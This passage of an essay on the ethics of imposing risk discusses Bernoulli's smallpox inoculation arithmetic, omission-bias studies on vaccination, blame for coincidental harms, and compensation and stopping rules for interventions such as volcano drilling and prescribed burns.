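Another of d'Alembert's objections concerns responsibility rather than averages. Gosztonyi describes d'Alembert's example of a father deciding whether to inoculate his son. If the boy dies within weeks of inoculation, the father has helped to cause the death, and he will find no consolation in good statistics. Bernoulli thought the state and the father had the same interest in inoculation. That may well be true if the father's only aim is his son's survival, but the father in d'Alembert's example also cares whether he caused the death.

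### Infecting the neighbours

Inoculated people could also pass smallpox on. According to Blower, Bernoulli estimated that universal inoculation would infect 13 people for every 8 who caught the natural disease, but he took the inoculated form to be 13 times less severe and four times less transmissible. He concluded that infection from natural smallpox was 32 times as great (8 × 13 × 4 ÷ 13).

This compares inoculating everyone with inoculating nobody. When only some families inoculate, their children can infect unprotected neighbours. Suppose each inoculation leads to k extra natural infections, counting everyone further down the chain. Each inoculation then causes 1/200 + k/8 deaths on average, which is below 1 in 13 if k is less than about 0.58. Total deaths could therefore fall even if every second inoculation led to one extra infection. But if only one in 25 did, half of the deaths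 caused by inoculation would be among neighbours.

Widespread inoculation could also protect people who are not inoculated. In Dietz and Heesterbeek's model, which ignores infection from inoculated people, smallpox can no longer persist once about 80 percent of the population is immune. A family that refuses inoculation may risk catching smallpox from inoculated neighbours early on but share the protection later.

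### Harm done and harm allowed

Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. We can account for this by counting each death from inoculation as w deaths from natural smallpox. If inoculation kills 1 in 200 people, it still reduces the weighted total as long as w is below about 15. At Jurin's figure of 1 in 50, w has to be below 4.

The general break-even rule changes in a similar way. If an intervention raises the likelihood of a disaster from p to p + d, and the added disasters count w times as much, the required cut in severity becomes

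r > wd/(p + wd).

When the likelihood doubles, this is 50 percent for w = 1, 67 percent for w = 2 and 91 percent for w = 10. Someone who puts no limit on w cannot accept any added risk of causing a disaster.

Cassidy and colleagues say that philosophers strongly dispute whether the distinction is justified, but that people and the law often assume it. They contrast weighing all expected harm equally with the intuition that it is wrong to impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it. The two views conflict most when an intervention protects one group by endangering another. For example, diverting lava from a factory may send it into houses. When crews on the Icelandic island of Heimaey cooled a lava flow with seawater in 1973, pressure built up behind the cooled front and lava broke out elsewhere.

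Sven Ove Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage, a test that does not simply add up harm. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, similarly defends judging a policy by what each person stands to gain or lose before the outcome is known, even when somebody is almost certain to be harmed. Inoculating a child passes both tests if the child's own chance of survival improves. Sending lava towards someone else's house fails both unless the owner gets something in return, such as protection from the next flow.

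Unanimous consent would settle many of these cases, but it is hard to obtain. If 1,000 people live in a valley and each has an independent 99 percent chance of agreeing to a plan, the chance that all agree is about 1 in 23,000. A rule requiring unanimity would let any one resident block the plan and leave the other 999 in danger without their consent.

People with the least power to refuse have often carried the risk. In a 1760 public address, *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, Bernoulli proposed that a hospital inoculate its orphans, unless there was a medical reason not to, and publish the results each year. *Fire with Fire* reports that European princes and nobles often sponsored trials on children in charitable institutions before accepting inoculation themselves. If Bernoulli's figures were right, the orphans were better off. But the trials were meant to test such figures,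 and the princes could see the results before deciding whether to take the risk themselves.

### Whether refusing every added risk makes sense

Bernoulli's address includes an argument against refusing inoculation on principle. Suppose fourteen equally deadly diseases cause all deaths, and doctors can prevent each with an inoculation that kills 1 in 100. Anyone who refuses one inoculation because it might kill should refuse all fourteen. Someone who accepts them all has an 87 percent chance (0.99^14) of surviving them and living to old age. The inoculations would kill 13 percent of people, about half the share that ordinary diseases of the time killed in the first year of life alone.

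Someone whose only rule is never to cause a death can consistently refuse all fourteen, but someone who refuses because they want fewer deaths is being inconsistent. Everyone in the example bears the risk for their own benefit, so the example doesn't address the harder problem of imposing a risk on some people to benefit others.

Inaction is often less clear-cut than it was for a parent deciding about inoculation. A forest agency that declines to light a prescribed burn may be putting out natural fires on the same land, which affects how much fuel builds up. A central bank that doesn't raise interest rates is still choosing a rate. In such cases, officials can't follow "do no harm" by leaving things alone, because every option is an intervention.

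The precautionary principle has a similar difficulty. Cassidy and colleagues distinguish a weak version, which requires people to look for risks even when an action appears safe, from a strong version, which forbids new interventions until people understand the risks. They call the strong version "self-paralyzing", because studying a volcano may itself require risky drilling. This objection holds only if the ban covers research. A rule that allowed small tests in remote places but banned full-scale use would avoid the objection and be close to what Cassidy and colleagues recommend. They suggest testing on uninhabited volcanic islands, though these are often rich in wildlife.

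Small tests are of little use when they can set off a large release, as on a fault. A ban on intervening in faults until people understand the effects could therefore last indefinitely. Such a ban may be right, but justifying it requires comparing the risks of intervening and waiting. At Lake Nyos, that comparison favoured intervening.

### Experiments on vaccination

*Omission bias* is the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that flu would kill 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Respondents gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

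Someone who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Many respondents set a much lower limit, averaging about 5 in 10,000, as if a death from the vaccine were twice as bad as a death from flu. Respondents were more reluctant when told that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show whether their child was in that group.

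Later results were mixed. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) gave students and other adults a choice between balanced risks, and most chose to vaccinate. They argued that earlier studies had overstated how common reluctance was because of the way they asked people for the highest vaccine risk they would accept. In their data, people mostly chose the option they expected to regret less, whether that was vaccinating or not.

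Baron and Ritov replied with new experiments in *Omission Bias, Individual Differences, and Normality* (2004), which again found omission bias, although some participants had the opposite bias. Participants' judgments seemed to depend mainly on whether an option caused harm directly, and less on whether it involved action. A later meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022), found a moderate average effect that varied widely between studies. Omission bias is probably real but not universal, and answers about an imaginary child may differ from what parents do.

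Whether reluctance to impose a risk is a bias depends on whether the people put at risk also benefit. A parent who refuses a vaccine that would halve a child's chance of dying is putting their own conscience ahead of the child's safety. An official who hesitates to endanger one village to protect another has a better reason, because the people in the first village gain nothing.

### Blame for coincidences

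People may blame an intervention for harm that would have happened anyway. Bernoulli pointed out in his address that about 60 of 20,000 four-year-olds, or 1 in 333, would die in any given month. A London hospital had reported 1 death in 593 inoculations, so he thought it possible that inoculation carried no risk. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the hospital's figure covered patients of all ages, and doctors who turned away sick children would expect fewer deaths than average.

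The problem was worse for newborns. In Bernoulli's table, other diseases kill 283 of 1,300 children in the first year. Even if those deaths were spread evenly, about 1 in 55 infants would die in the month after a harmless procedure. Bernoulli suspected that English doctors had stopped inoculating newborns partly because they feared the public would blame them for these deaths.

Cassidy and colleagues expect more disputes of this kind as companies drill near volcanoes. People in the Philippines have already blamed geothermal projects for eruptions, including Pinatubo's in 1991. If companies worked for ten years at each of ten volcanoes, and each volcano had a 1 percent chance a year of erupting naturally, the chance of at least one eruption during the work would be 63 percent. It might be impossible to prove that the drilling did not contribute to it.

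Blame can discourage officials from acting even when they judge the risks correctly. Suppose a town has a 10 percent chance of a disaster, and an intervention would lower it to 2 percent. Suppose also that the public blames the official for one in ten natural disasters, but for every disaster that follows an intervention. The official's chance of being blamed is then 1 percent without the intervention and 2 percent with it. An official who wants to avoid blame will not intervene, which leaves the town with five times the risk. Fear of blame may also partly explain why the Forest Service suspended burning after its escaped fires in New Mexico.

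Doing nothing does not always protect officials. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over reassurances they gave before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. But the case concerned what the defendants told the public, and it could make experts more reluctant to give any advice.

### Compensation, shared decisions and stopping rules

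Compensation can make an intervention acceptable to people who would otherwise lose by it. Suppose an intervention reduces expected harm from $10 million to $6 million, but $1 million of the remaining harm falls on people who were previously safe. The people it protects are $5 million better off, so they could pay the others $1 million and still be $4 million better off. This works for damaged houses, but money can't compensate someone who has died.

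In the United States, a national programme pays people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove negligence, and a tax on each dose funds it. Congress also set aside nearly $4 billion in 2022 for losses from the merged New Mexico fire. Such funds cover harm caused by an intervention, but a family that loses its house in an ordinary wildfire after officials have decided against a burn usually has no similar claim. If an agency has to pay for its escaped burns but not for the wildfires it could have prevented, compensation gives it another reason not to burn. A general fund for both kinds of fire loss would avoid this but would also weaken the agency's incentive to burn carefully.

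Sharing a decision spreads the blame and gives the people at risk a say. Cassidy and colleagues note that UNESCO oversaw the decision to degas Lake Nyos. They adapt principles for climate engineering that call for public participation, open publication of results, independent assessment, and rules in place before anyone acts. Consultation can also end a project. Residents near Naples objected to scientific drilling at the Campi Flegrei volcano. Scientists presented reassuring data, but the local authority withdrew the licences. The residents may have understood the risk and seen little benefit to themselves from the drilling, though Cassidy and colleagues treat the episode mainly as a failure to communicate.

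Fifty-eight experts rated the likelihood and severity of each danger in a project to drill into magma at Krafla in Iceland. They judged the highest risks, gas release and steam explosions, acceptable if the team monitored the site continuously and had evacuation plans ready. The ratings used a risk matrix, which can rank rare, severe dangers badly. The experts came from geoscience, engineering and drilling, and people living nearby may not agree with them about which risks are acceptable.

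A stopping rule fixes in advance the measurement at which work must slow down or end. Geothermal operators use "traffic light" systems, under which they continue, reduce the flow or stop depending on the size of the earthquakes they record. An agreed limit protects a manager who stops early from complaints about the cost, and makes it harder for one who carries on to claim that the danger was unclear. The rule prevents harm only if stopping the work also stops the danger, which was true of the hose at Lake Nyos but not of the pumps at Basel. At sites like Basel, the limit has to be low enough to allow for earthquakes after the shutdown, so operators will often have to stop for tremors that would not have led to a damaging earthquake.
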